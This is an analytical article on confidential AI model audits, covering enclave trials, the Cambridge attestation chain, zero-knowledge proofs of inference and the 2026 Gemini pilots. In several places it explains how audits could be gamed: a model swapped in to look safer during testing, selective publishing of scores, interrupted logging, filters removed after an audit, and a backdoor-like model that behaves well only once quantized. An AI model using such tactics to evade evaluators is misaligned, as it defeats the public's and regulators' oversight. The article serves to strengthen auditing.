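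Trask and colleagues are more concerned about large clusters. When many GPUs share the work, the timing of the messages between them could reveal information about the model, and they write that researchers still have to deal with this. Beers and Toner are more optimistic. They accept that larger models will require "significant engineering work" but consider the foundational research problems solved, and they conclude that companies can no longer use privacy, security or intellectual property as conclusive excuses for refusing outside researchers. The trial involved no secrets, so it can't support that conclusion. Beers and Toner also weren't entirely detached observers. OpenMined has since thanked their research centre, Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, for early support of PySyft, and thanked Toner by name.

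Trask and colleagues answer much of this criticism. They write that they did not intend to demonstrate scale, and that the trial "is not about the attestation process" but about how two organisations jointly approve a computation on private assets. GPT-2 was a sensible choice for that purpose, because a larger model would have made the trial slower and more expensive without revealing much more about how people reach agreement.

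The answer works less well for the trial's lack of real secrets, because secrets affect the approval process itself. An Anthropic employee who signed a faulty program in the trial would have put nothing at risk. With the weights of a current Claude model in the enclave, the same signature would presumably need the consent of security staff and lawyers. Someone would also have to examine every outside package that the test code imports, since any of them could contain a way to leak the weights. Agreement took 27 minutes when a mistake would have done no harm, and it could easily take days or weeks with real weights. The time each organisation needed to obtain internal permission would have been a better guide, but Trask and colleagues did not publish it.

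### What followed

OpenMined later took a similar view of the trial. In its 2026 announcement of the Gemini test, *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, OpenMined credits the 2024 work with useful feedback on security and usability but concedes that it "did not accomplish the central milestone" of two organisations protecting their actual confidential assets.

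Good Ventures, a philanthropic foundation, lists a grant of $10,943,400 over two years to OpenMined for "using PySyft and secure enclaves for frontier model evaluations". Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, recommended the grant and had earlier recommended $6 million for OpenMined's software for outside auditors. OpenMined also credits the Christchurch Call, Google, Microsoft, Twitter and Meta, among others, with early funding and support for PySyft.

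In March 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed a research agreement with OpenMined to study evaluations in which the model, the data or the benchmark has to stay confidential. According to NIST's *Announcement* (2026), the work will use PySyft and inform voluntary standards.

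## Can a test result be tied to the model that people later use?

The 2024 trial ended when the enclave sent its result to one researcher. Even if the enclave had held a real product, nothing would have tied that result to the model that the company's customers later used. A company that honestly served the tested model could still update it a week later, and the published score would then apply to a model that nobody used any more.

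In June 2025, Schnabl and colleagues at Cambridge described a design in which an enclave runs the test and signs a record of the model, the test and the score. The record goes into a transparency log, a public list that can grow but that nobody can edit. The company then serves its customers from another enclave, which shuts down if the model loaded into it doesn't match the log. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), which summarizes a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, describes proof of which model version is running as technically tractable and commercially useful.

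### Six goals

Schnabl and colleagues assume that the model owner won't share its weights, that the evaluator shares its test only with a regulator, and that everything runs on a host's machines that neither side trusts. Under these conditions they set six goals:

1. **Model verifiability.** The attestation contains hashes of the weights and the model's code, so it identifies the model.
2. **Audit verifiability.** The result comes from an approved version of the test.
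3. **Confidentiality.** The weights and the test both stay secret.
4. **Transparency.** The hashes of the enclave's software, the model and the test are public, and anyone can rebuild the software from source.
5. **Statelessness.** The enclave keeps nothing from one user's session to the next.
6. **Output verifiability.** A user can check that an answer came from the audited model.

The sixth goal distinguishes this project from the 2024 trial because it concerns the people who use the model after the test. The design has to withstand attackers who intercept or alter network traffic, and insiders at the host who copy the machine's memory or roll it back to an earlier state. It doesn't cover attackers who only block communication.

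### One model through three protocols

Suppose a company wants to sell a language model called Juniper. An evaluator has a secret set of 500 harmful requests and a program that counts how many a model refuses. A regulator has read and approved both. In Schnabl and colleagues' notation, the model is $M$, the program is the audit code $AC$, and the requests are the audit data $AD$. They write $A_{in \to out}$ for an attestation that the enclave's software took an input with one hash and produced an output with another.

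Juniper is too large for the enclave that will run the test, so the company first needs a smaller copy, $M_q$. Quantization produces one by storing the weights at lower numerical precision, for example with 4 bits each instead of 16, at some cost in accuracy. The company could do this on its own machines, but outsiders would then have only its word that the small copy came from Juniper. In the first protocol, an enclave does it instead. The company checks the enclave's attestation and sends Juniper in encrypted form. The enclave decrypts the model, quantizes it, hashes both versions and signs the two hashes together:

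$$A_{M \to M_q} = \mathrm{Attest}(\{h_M, h_{M_q}\})$$

The secure hardware returns the encrypted small copy of the model to the company and publishes the attestation in the log. Anyone can then confirm that the file with hash $h_{M_q}$ came from the file with hash $h_M$, without seeing either file.

The second protocol is the audit. The company and the evaluator each check a new enclave's attestation before uploading their secrets. The enclave runs the model and the test code in a sandbox, a closed-off area that stops either from tampering with the rest of the enclave. It releases only a single overall result, $R$. For example, the small copy of Juniper might refuse 97% of the requests. The enclave publishes this score with an attestation, $A_{M_q,\,AC+AD \to R}$, and shuts down.

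The pseudocode for this step contains a mistake. As printed, the enclave signs the hashes of the model and the test but publishes the score separately, without a signature, so anyone could attach a different score to a genuine attestation. Elsewhere in the paper, Schnabl and colleagues make clear that the attestation should bind the score as well.

In the third protocol, the company serves Juniper to the public. A new enclave downloads both attestations from the log and includes them in its own. The company loads the full model, and the enclave hashes it and shuts down if the hash is not the one in the log. A user then checks the enclave's attestation and sends an encrypted prompt, $p$. With the answer, $x$, the user receives one more attestation, $A_{M,\,p \to x,\,R}$. It completes a chain:

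$$x \;\leftarrow\; M \;\rightarrow\; M_q \;\rightarrow\; R$$

The chain of attestations links the answer to Juniper, Juniper to the small copy that an enclave made from it, and the small copy to its score of 97%. If the answer is harmful, the user can take the attestation to a regulator as evidence of what the audit missed. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could prove in court which model was driving when an accident happened. The chain also exposes honest mistakes, such as deploying the wrong version.

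A user can verify every link in this chain and still not know what the 97% result means, because the questions are secret and the log contains only their hash. The user has to rely on the regulator to vouch for the test.

### What the log adds

Without a public log, the company could show a regulator one attestation and its customers another, or quietly discard a bad result. In the Cambridge design, the enclave publishes each score without needing the company's approval. That would make it harder for a company to test many private variants and publish only the best score, as Meta could on Chatbot Arena.

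A model owner who runs the host could still keep a poor score out of the log. The host controls the enclave's network connection, so the owner could let the test finish and cut the connection before the enclave published the result. The enclave also publishes an attestation when it starts. If the log included these attestations, an interrupted run would appear as a start with no matching result. An ordinary crash would leave the same trace, so somebody would have to look for such gaps and ask for explanations.

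A hash also doesn't identify who submitted a model, so ten failed variants of one model would appear as ten unrelated numbers unless the log recorded the submitter. The protocol doesn't include this record, but it would be easy to add.

### What the prototype measured

Schnabl and colleagues built their prototype on AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of the technology. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a public model with 8 billion parameters, quantized to 4 bits. They tested it on 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions), XSum (news articles to summarise) and ToxicChat (messages from real chatbot users, including a few attempts to get around a model's safeguards).

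They ran the same prompts in four set-ups. The first used four processor cores in an enclave, and the other three had no enclave. The second used four cores, the third used eight cores on a machine with the same rental price as the first, and the fourth ran the unquantized, 16-bit model on an Nvidia L40S GPU.

| | Enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | GPU, 16-bit model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
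| Price per hour | $0.38 | $0.19 | $0.38 | $0.89 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic responses | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |
| Summary similarity (higher is better) | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |

A token is a word or part of a word. At these speeds, 100,000 tokens take about 15 hours in the enclave and just over eight minutes on the GPU.

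In their introduction, Schnabl and colleagues say the enclave costs 2.2 times as much as ordinary processors and 21.7 times as much as a GPU. The first figure is right ($5.80 against $2.61), but the second is the cost of ordinary processors relative to the GPU ($2.61 against $0.12). The enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. Their evaluation section correctly describes the 21.7 as the overhead of running on processors, but the conclusion repeats the introduction's mistake.

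The error makes the prototype look better than it was, but very little of the extra cost comes from the enclave's protection. With four cores each, the enclave was only about 10% slower than the unprotected machine. Most of the factor of 2.2 comes from renting a larger machine to give the enclave four cores. The remaining gap comes from using CPUs instead of the usual GPUs. Schnabl and colleagues expect GPU enclaves to reduce the overhead to as little as five times.

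The quality scores show that the enclave produced sensible output, which was their main purpose, but they are too noisy to show much else. With 500 questions, chance can move a score near 50% by about four percentage points in either direction, and the two unprotected processor runs differed by that much even though they used the same model. The toxicity rate of 2.4% is 12 responses out of 500, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.4% to 4.1%. Fewer than 2% of ToxicChat messages are attempts to get around safeguards, so a sample of 500 would contain about nine, far too few to test how well a model resists them.

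Amazon designed the hardware, signed the attestations and operated the machines, so participants in a real audit on this system would have to trust one company in all three roles. Schnabl and colleagues report measurements for running benchmarks but none for serving users, the step that ties the score to the product. Their protocol listings also omit regular key replacement and protection against replayed messages, both of which they say a real system would need.

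Serving users this way may be the most demanding part. The design requires a new enclave for every session, and copying even this small model into one took up to two minutes. A large service would need a faster method. AI companies have their own reasons to develop one, since enclaves can also protect customers' data. Anthropic has published research with Pattern Labs, a security company, on processing users' data only in servers that can be verified as trustworthy.

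### Does a quantized copy speak for the original?

The enclave tested the small copy of Juniper, but the public uses the large one. Schnabl and colleagues write that the first protocol lets an owner deploy the full model while convincing others that the audit of the small one "is a valid approximation". The attestation proves where the copy came from, but it can't establish that the approximation is valid. Only testing can show whether the copy behaves like the original.

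The researchers also compared 2-bit, 4-bit and 8-bit versions of Llama outside the enclave and found little difference between the last two. The 4-bit version got 56.2% of its readable MMLU answers right, against 57.5% for the 8-bit version, and the toxicity rates were 2.4% and 2.2%. However, this comparison did not include the 16-bit model that the owner would serve. The only 16-bit results come from the GPU run, which also used different software and a different limit on text length, so the paper does not compare the small copy with the original under equal conditions.

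How much quantization changes a model's refusals depends heavily on the method. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) examined 51 versions of six small models. Six of the versions used Q4_K_M, the 4-bit format that Schnabl and colleagues tested. In that format, the share of harmful requests that a model refused never changed by more than 2.7 percentage points, as judged by another AI model. With AWQ and GPTQ, two other popular 4-bit methods, refusals fell by 12 to 68 percentage points in seven of 11 cases, while text quality held steady or improved. The worst case was a Llama model with 1 billion parameters.

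The Q4_K_M result is good news for the prototype, but it doesn't justify the general argument. The first protocol doesn't require a harmless quantization method, and a conventional quality benchmark would have missed most of the damage that Kadadekar found.

How much quantization changes a score also depends on the type of test. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (Twagirayezu and Mitra, 2026) used GPTQ on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the Cambridge prototype. At 4 bits, the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams barely changed, from 53.3% to 53.1%, but its score for open-ended medical conversations fell 23%, from 0.494 to 0.380. The second result is less certain, because it is based on 150 conversations and the model graded its own answers. At 8 bits, both scores stayed close to the original.

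These errors could work for or against the model's owner. If quantization weakens refusals, the copy will look less safe than the original, and the owner will get an unfairly bad score. If it weakens abilities, a test for dangerous knowledge will find less of it in the copy than the original has. The second error is more serious for the public, because auditors would clear a model more capable than the one they tested.

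A dishonest owner might also exploit the difference. Kadadekar cites work by Egashira and colleagues in which quantization activated harmful behaviour that the full-precision model had suppressed. To cheat in this audit, an owner would want the reverse, a model that behaves well only after quantization. The attestation would look the same for that model as for an honest owner's model.

The simplest solution is to serve the copy that passed the audit. An owner who doesn't want to sell a weaker product could test the full model in a GPU enclave, which Schnabl and colleagues say would work for the Llama model they used. They also suggest that the first protocol could cover other changes to a model, such as fine-tuning. That would be much harder to justify, because fine-tuning is meant to change how a model behaves.

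### When the product is more than the weights

Even if Juniper's owner serves exactly the weights that passed, customers may get something quite different from what the evaluator tested. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways a provider can change a service without the customer noticing. The provider can shorten the context that the model sees, swap the system prompt (the model's hidden instructions), or reduce the amount of reasoning before each answer, all without changing the hash of the weights.

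Even routine settings can affect a test result. In the Cambridge toxicity test, the system prompt told Llama to be a helpful assistant, responses were limited to 256 tokens, and the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, was 0.3. A commercial service might use a system prompt of several pages, a higher temperature and a much higher limit on response length. The 97% result would still be true of Juniper's weights, but it would be weaker evidence about the service.

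Enclaves can cover much of this if they measure more than the weights. The Cambridge design already encrypts the user's prompt on its way to the enclave, so the host can't add instructions to it. If the enclave's own software adds a system prompt, the enclave has to measure that prompt too. In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), the attestation also covers the prompt template and the scoring rubric, and a public log holds the approved hash of each. In *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026), a loading program checks the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens) against approved hashes before the model can start.

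Filters are harder to deal with. Many AI services run separate classifiers that block dangerous requests or answers. These would also have to run inside the enclave, because prompts are unreadable outside it. A filter that the owner adds after the audit will usually make the service safer than the score suggests, but removing one is a bigger problem. If Juniper refused 97% of the requests with a filter's help and the owner later switched the filter off, the weights would still match the log. The evaluator should test the whole system and have the enclave hash all of it.

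The more the hash covers, the more often it changes. Correcting a typo in the system prompt changes it just as adding an instruction to ignore safety rules does. If every change breaks the link to the audit, the owner has to repeat the test before each release or serve customers without a valid score. A company that needs to block a newly discovered attack within hours can't wait for a long audit. Someone would have to decide in advance which parts the owner may change without retesting.

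Repeating an approved test automatically would take much less work than the first audit, because both sides have already agreed on the code. But it would give the model's owner a score for every version it submits. The owner could try small changes and keep whichever version scored best, without seeing any of the questions. To prevent this, the evaluator would need to limit the number of runs or replace the questions regularly.

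### Proofs without an enclave

These attestations all depend on the chip's maker. A zero-knowledge proof can link a score to a model without that dependence, because its security comes from mathematics. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) proposed such a link in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, more than a year before the Cambridge project. A zkSNARK is a type of zero-knowledge proof that is short and quick to check.

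In their scheme, the model owner publishes $H(W)$, a hash of the weights $W$. The owner then runs the test and proves, for each question, that a model with this hash produced the answer. The bundle of proofs, $\Pi$, accompanies the score. Later, a user who doubts an answer $f(x^*)$ to a prompt $x^*$ can demand a proof, $\pi$, for that answer alone:

$$\text{test: } (\Pi,\; H(W),\; \text{score}) \qquad\qquad \text{use: } (x^*,\; f(x^*),\; \pi,\; H(W))$$

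If the two hashes match, the answer came from the same model that received the score. South and colleagues call this approach "predict, then prove", because the user gets the answer immediately and the slow proof can come later, or only on request.

In 2024, this approach was very slow. The largest language model in the study had 250,000 parameters, about 32,000 times fewer than the Llama model in the Cambridge prototype, and proving a single token took 46 minutes. At that speed, a test of 500 multiple-choice questions with one-token answers would have taken 16 days on one machine. *DiFR* (2025) collected figures showing that by the following year, another system needed about the same time per token for a model with 7 billion parameters. Schnabl and colleagues dismissed the approach in 2025 because it was orders of magnitude slower than theirs.

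In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, an open-source prototype for proving which model produced an answer. Researchers at Anthropic built it with colleagues at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, and tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a public model with 400 billion parameters. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that it processes about 110 tokens per second on one H100 GPU, and that anyone can check a proof in about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor. The only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens, according to *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026). At FlashProve's speed, 500 multiple-choice questions would take less than an hour and a half.

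Proving an answer still takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as producing it, so a company is unlikely to prove everything it serves. Random checks would be much cheaper. If a company secretly answers a fraction $f$ of requests with a different model, and users or a regulator demand proofs for $k$ randomly chosen answers, the chance of catching at least one substitution is

$$1 - (1 - f)^k$$

If the company substituted 1% of its answers, 300 checks would catch it about 95% of the time. Proving one answer in a thousand would add less than 10% to the company's computing bill. The company must not know in advance which answers it will have to prove, and it must sign every answer so that it can't later deny giving it.

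FlashProve also has a version of the quantization problem. Its proofs cover a model that uses only whole-number arithmetic, while commercial services use faster floating-point arithmetic, in which tiny rounding differences can change the next word. Solberg (2026) reports in *Sable* that FlashProve's whole-number model preferred a different next token from the 16-bit original at 7% to 9% of positions. By default, each proof also covers only one token of the output, which is enough for a multiple-choice answer, but longer replies require an optional mode with a looser standard. Song objects that a whole-number model "is not what runs" and proposes checking random samples of the ordinary computation instead. At the default settings of Song's system, however, a provider could skip almost half the work on every answer and still pass.

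Solberg's own system, Sable, proves every token of a reply, including any random choices. For a model with 32 billion parameters, it handles 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds for 6.4 cents, or about $1.56 per 100,000 tokens. The Cambridge enclave costs $5.80 per 100,000 tokens with a model a quarter of the size, but that overstates the cost of enclaves in general, because those with GPUs add only a few percent to the cost of running a model. Sable also isn't zero-knowledge. Each proof reveals a little about the weights, and about 20,000 proofs would expose a secret model, so Solberg recommends Sable for models whose weights are already public.

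The greatest weakness of all these proofs for a confidential audit is that whoever produces one needs both the weights and the questions. If the model owner produces it, the owner sees the test. South and colleagues describe ways to hide a benchmark from the public, but not from the party that runs the model. A proof can therefore replace the enclave that serves customers more easily than the one that runs the test. An enclave could also run the secret test once, and proofs could then link later answers to the same weights. For this to work, the enclave would have to test the whole-number version of the model and publish the fingerprint that the proof system uses. Otherwise, the score and the proofs would again refer to different models.

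## What did the 2026 tests of Google's Gemini model show?

In July and August 2026, two outside evaluators tested a Gemini model on unpublished questions. Google has never released the model's weights, and the tests ran inside an enclave on Google's own cloud. The Cambridge prototype and the 2024 trial had both used public models and public questions, so a leak would have done no harm. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that studies how outsiders could audit AI companies, ran its test first, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute followed. Google announced both tests on 27 August, the same day Trask and colleagues published a joint technical report on them.

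The pilots show that a large AI company and independent evaluators were willing to rely on an enclave when both had something to lose. They provide much less evidence about whether the enclave would have stopped Google from reading the questions, because Google owned the model, ran the machine and vouched for its software.

### Real weights and real questions

The tests used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Google released it for general use in July 2025 and described it as the fastest and cheapest model in the Gemini 2.5 family, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

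AVERI took its prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. The benchmark sends a model prompts that a dangerous user might write, and checks whether each response breaks a written standard. MLCommons keeps some prompts in reserve to replace those already in use. AVERI used a selection from this reserve, which no model had ever processed. The prompts covered cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm, violent crime, and chemical, biological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Suppliers had produced them under non-disclosure agreements, and even the working groups that design the benchmark had not generally seen them. The Singapore institute brought its own private prompts, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore's context.

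Trask and colleagues believe that no enclave had previously protected one organisation's "frontier-class" weights and another's closed benchmark at the same time. The closest precedent they mention is MedPerf, an MLCommons platform for testing medical AI on data that never leaves the institution holding it. It had already been used to evaluate encrypted medical-imaging models inside the same Google service.

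The model was the budget member of its family and about a year old when AVERI tested it, so calling it "frontier-class" is generous. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Model Evaluation* (2026) gives results for a successor as of March 2026, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* describes a newer one that was already out by early August. A thief would gain much less from the old model than from Google's best one, so the pilots don't show that Google would risk its most valuable weights in the same way.

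Even so, Gemini was a commercial product with secret weights, and Google had to decide whether to let outsiders test it on unfamiliar software. OpenMined thanks Google's security, legal and engineering staff for engaging seriously with that software.

### One machine and seven steps

The test ran on a single machine in Google's cloud with one Nvidia H100 GPU. Its Intel processor used Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), which encrypts the memory of a whole virtual machine, much like the AMD feature in the 2024 trial. The machine ran Confidential Space, a Google Cloud service with a locked-down operating system for work on confidential data. OpenMined's PySyft, Nvidia's attestation software and Google's programs for running Gemini ran on top of it.

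Google loaded the weights uncompressed. If that means full precision, the pilots avoided the problem in the Cambridge design, where the enclave could test only a smaller copy of the model.

Trask and colleagues set out a procedure in seven steps:

1. The model owner gathers the weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator gathers the questions and any scoring code. Both confirm that they want to go ahead.
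2. One of them starts a GPU enclave and pays for it. This gives that party the power to switch the enclave off, but no other privilege.
3. Each side asks the enclave for an attestation.
4. If the two sides' code has to fit together closely, each can upload a mock version of its model or test for the other to practise on. If the model has a standard interface, it's enough to name it.
5. Each side uploads its real assets and its code, with any secret passages blacked out.
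6. Each side receives the other's code, along with the result of an automatic check on the blacked-out passages, and decides whether to approve it.
7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the code and releases the result to one or both of them, as they agreed beforehand.

In the 2026 tests, the model and questions enter the enclave before both sides review the code, whereas in the 2024 trial both organisations approved the code before their servers sent the real model and questions. An evaluator who rejects the model owner's code has therefore already uploaded the questions, and relies on PySyft to block any code that lacks both approvals. That is reasonable if both sides have checked that the genuine PySyft is running, but a flaw in PySyft could expose the questions even if the evaluator rejects the code.

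Much of the work behind this procedure dealt with practical problems that had little to do with cryptography. OpenMined lists some that it has worked on since 2017. Organisations don't want to open new holes in their firewalls, they install software updates at different times, and a researcher may have to write a program for another organisation's private objects without ever seeing them. Any of these problems could stop a company from taking part, however good the enclave is.

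### Approving code that the other side can't read

The hardest step is the sixth, in which each side may have to approve code that it can't fully read. Trask and colleagues rely on their allow-list of approved functions, which limits what the blacked-out passages can do. The functions come from public libraries like PyTorch and JAX, so the company needs to hide only which ones its model uses and how it combines them. The list can include a function that adds two arrays of numbers, because that function can't send data anywhere, but it excludes a function that starts a server, because that one could.

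OpenMined's syft-restrict program checks that the hidden passages call only functions on the list. If none of those functions can send data out of the enclave, or save it where other software would send it out, then no combination of them can either.

This argument depends on both the list and the checker being correct. Someone has to examine each function, including what it does internally, before adding it to the list. The checker also has to catch disguised calls, since a Python program can construct a function's name as the program runs. Trask and colleagues do not report trying to get a forbidden call past syft-restrict.

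An evaluator can use the same method to hide its scoring code from the model owner, but a ban on network functions gives less protection in this case. The evaluator normally receives the result, so its hidden code could copy some of the weights into the result without using the network. The evaluator's list therefore also has to exclude functions that could leak the owner's intellectual property. These are harder to identify, because a function that copies numbers from one array to another is harmless when the numbers are test scores but not when they are weights.

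In the Gemini pilots, "not all code could be inspected or allowlisted", Trask and colleagues write, because replacing all the proprietary functions with open ones was too large an engineering job for the project. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite Model Card* states that the company trained the model with JAX, one of the open libraries that would suit an allow-list, but for the pilots Google ran the finished model on its own model server.

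The accounts of the pilots don't state how much code escaped the check or what it did. The amount may matter less than it seems, because a single unchecked function could leak every question if it can both read the prompts and reach the network. The pilots therefore show how the allow-list is meant to work, but not that it can protect an evaluator from a real commercial model's software.

### Where the pilots departed from the design

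Trask and colleagues spend most of their paper on a general design, then list where the pilots fell short of it.

| | In the design | In the pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Model owner's code | The evaluator reads it, or a program confirms that it calls only approved functions | Some of Google's code went through neither check |
| Operating system | Anyone can rebuild it from source and get the same measurement | Outsiders can't reproduce the individual builds |
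| Attestation | Each participant checks the report, with no central service to trust | Google's services sign and verify the report |
| What the evaluator receives | Overall scores | The model's answers, which AVERI decrypted and graded |

AVERI could only partly verify the operating system. The source code of Confidential Space is public, but Google adds private signing keys to each build, so an outsider who compiles the same source will not get an identical file. Google publishes the measurements that users should expect, and an outside party has validated its build process. AVERI could therefore compare the machine's measurement with the published one, but it had to trust Google and the outside party that the published measurement matched the public source code.

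AVERI knew about Google's unchecked code and accepted the set-up. Evaluators are entitled to decide how much risk to take with a test, and AVERI is better placed than most to judge because its subject is auditing AI companies. MLCommons supplied the prompts and also took part, and two of its staff co-wrote the paper. The consent of AVERI and MLCommons is a good reason to think the risk was acceptable for this test, but it doesn't give extra protection to a later evaluator with more dangerous questions.

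Trask and colleagues mention AVERI's consent when discussing the proprietary code, before they discuss the operating system and the attestation. It isn't clear whether AVERI considered those separately, or whether the Singapore institute received the same information.

### Could Google have read the questions?

The central security claim for enclaves is that the host and the chip's manufacturer would have to collude to cheat. How much this protects an evaluator depends on who fills the other roles.

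To read AVERI's questions in an enclave hosted by an independent company, Google would have to persuade the host to run altered software that saved a copy of them. The altered software would have a different measurement, so Google and the host would also need Intel's help to forge the report. The host and Intel would both have to risk their reputations for Google's benefit, though neither has a stake in the test.

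If Google hosts the enclave itself, the protection is weaker because Google would need only Intel's help to get around it, rather than help from both Intel and another host. An evaluator might still reasonably think that Intel would refuse.

In the pilots, Google's services also signed and verified the attestation. Google could in principle have started an ordinary machine with the altered software and had its attestation service certify the machine as a proper enclave. AVERI's check would have succeeded, and AVERI would then have sent its questions to a machine whose contents Google could read. Intel would not have been involved and could not have noticed. Only a separate check of Intel's own signature by AVERI could have prevented this, and Trask and colleagues don't mention one. Nvidia's software attests the GPU, but a genuine GPU doesn't prove that the rest of the machine is running unaltered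 software.

In this arrangement, Google would therefore have little need to collude with Intel to deceive an evaluator, and an evaluator who doesn't trust Google cannot rely on Intel as a check. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that Google's place in the verification path "increases the trust placed in it", which is true but understates the problem.

Google would not have needed to forge an attestation to obtain the questions. The unchecked part of its code ran inside the enclave, where the questions were readable. If that code had contained a way to send them out, every measurement and signature could still have been genuine. Such a leak is less likely because the model server received its prompts through Unix domain sockets, which connect programs on the same machine, so it didn't need a network connection. But Trask and colleagues do not say whether anything prevented it from using one.

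There is no sign that Google did any of this, and it had little reason to. The model was old, and nobody published a score. Google also sells Confidential Space to companies that want to keep their data from Google, and one forged attestation could ruin that business if anyone discovered it.

The pilots also protected the test questions better than an ordinary test through an API, where questions can accidentally end up in the next training run through routine logging or an engineer's carelessness. Isaac and colleagues, who announced the pilots for Google DeepMind, say that contracts and promises not to keep logs have long protected outside evaluators' prompts, and they present the enclave as an additional safeguard. It is a good safeguard against accidental leaks, because most of the ways Google could have obtained the questions would have required deliberate fraud, although the unchecked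 code could also have leaked them by accident.

The arrangement offers much less assurance when the company has a strong motive to cheat, which is when an audit matters most. Isaac and colleagues write that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". It would be more accurate to say that Google could not see them if its own software and services worked as the company claims.

Google's secrets were safer than AVERI's because the weights stayed on Google's machines, and AVERI could reach them only through PySyft. Google took on little more risk than it does when it answers a paying customer. This probably made it easier for Google to agree, but it also meant the pilots did not test one of the technology's main promises, that a company can put its weights on a computer it doesn't control. The 2024 trial used a more neutral host, Microsoft, but had no real weights to protect. None of the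 four demonstrations has combined real secrets with a host independent of the model owner.

### Which model did AVERI test?

Google's control of the machine also affects what the evaluators could know about the model. In the Cambridge design, the enclave publishes a hash of the weights so that customers can later check that they are using the model that passed. Trask and colleagues' attestation covered the software that ran Gemini, but they do not report a hash of the weights or any comparison with the version that Google sells.

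AVERI apparently had to take Google's word that the weights in the enclave were those of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Google knew that a test was coming and could have loaded a more cautious version. An evaluator could check for this by sending some harmless, non-secret prompts to both the enclave and Google's public service and comparing the answers, but small differences would be hard to interpret. Google trained the model on its own TPU chips, and if it also runs the public service on them, rounding differences between a TPU and an Nvidia GPU could change some answers even if the weights were identical.

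This may not matter much for a private exercise between partners, but a regulator that wanted to certify the product based on such a test would need the link that the Cambridge researchers designed.

### What came out of the enclave

The paper gives two different accounts of what the evaluator receives. In a diagram of the design, the enclave sends the evaluator only aggregate metrics, such as the share of harmful prompts that the model refused. According to the description of the pilot, however, AVERI decrypted the model's outputs and its staff evaluated them. OpenMined adds that Google could see neither the prompts nor the responses. The individual responses therefore seem to have left the enclave in a form that only AVERI could read.

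Getting the full answers was probably better for AVERI than getting a single percentage, which would have revealed very little about why the model failed on a particular prompt. Google gave up almost nothing by sharing them, because anyone can pay for answers from Gemini. The owner of a model that the public can't use might object to sharing full answers, since they contain much more information than a score.

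Grading the answers outside the enclave also simplified the test, because AVERI did not need to put confidential scoring code inside it. The pilot therefore probably did not test the part of the allow-list scheme that hides an evaluator's code from the model owner.

However, an enclave cannot attest to a score that people work out elsewhere. In the Cambridge design, the enclave runs the scoring program and publishes the score with an attestation. With human graders, it could at most sign the encrypted answers, and the public would have to trust the graders' scores. MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard* says that AILuminate normally uses specialised AI models to decide which responses break its rules. AVERI's grades might therefore not be comparable with ordinary AILuminate results, even if AVERI published them.

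MINT Research says that AVERI gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale figures, and that no safety score for Gemini became public.

### What the participants did not publish

Trask and colleagues do not give the number of prompts, the running time or the cost. They describe no attempt by an outside security firm or the participants to break into the system. The benchmark version is given as 1.0 in one place and 1.4 in another, so it is unclear which one AVERI used.

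The number of prompts would matter a great deal for judging Gemini's safety, but much less for judging whether the procedure works. The lack of an attack is a more serious gap. A successful run shows that the software can handle a real model and real questions from start to finish. It doesn't show that the weights and questions stayed secret, because a leak would not have interrupted the test. Evidence of secrecy can only come from having someone try to steal them.

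The paper puts the computing overhead at less than 5%, but this figure comes from Nvidia's 2023 work on the H100, not from the pilots. Google could have measured the overhead by running the same prompts with and without the protection, perhaps using public questions instead of the secret ones.

The most important figure missing from the pilots' results is how much time people spent on them. The 2024 trial took 28 minutes, but the pilots were the first chance to learn how long approval takes when a mistake could expose a company's weights or spoil a benchmark. Trask and colleagues write only that the work "required a high level of joint human coordination". Because they consider legal agreements and code review the main bottleneck, a count of the hours or weeks spent would have been more useful than any GPU measurement.

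The Singapore test is almost undocumented. Published accounts give its subject and place it after AVERI's, but they omit who graded the answers and what the institute concluded about the model or the method. This is a pity because Isaac and colleagues expect the technique to be particularly important for evaluators like national institutes. The Singapore institute also contributes to an international series on good practice in AI evaluation. One article in that series, *What information should AI evaluators share?* from Canada's innovation department (ISED), recommends that evaluators provide enough information for others to understand and trust their results. As evaluations of Gemini, the pilots don't meet that standard because they gave the public no results.

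It would be unfair to judge the tests only in this way, because the partners mainly wanted to show that such a test was possible. The safety of a year-old budget model was secondary. Brundage had already written in *The Launch of AVERI* that the institute's audit pilots aim "to go from 0 to 1 rather than 1 to 100". Keeping the findings private may also have made it easier for Google to take part. But other evaluators would look to a first demonstration for times, costs and problems before deciding whether to try the method.

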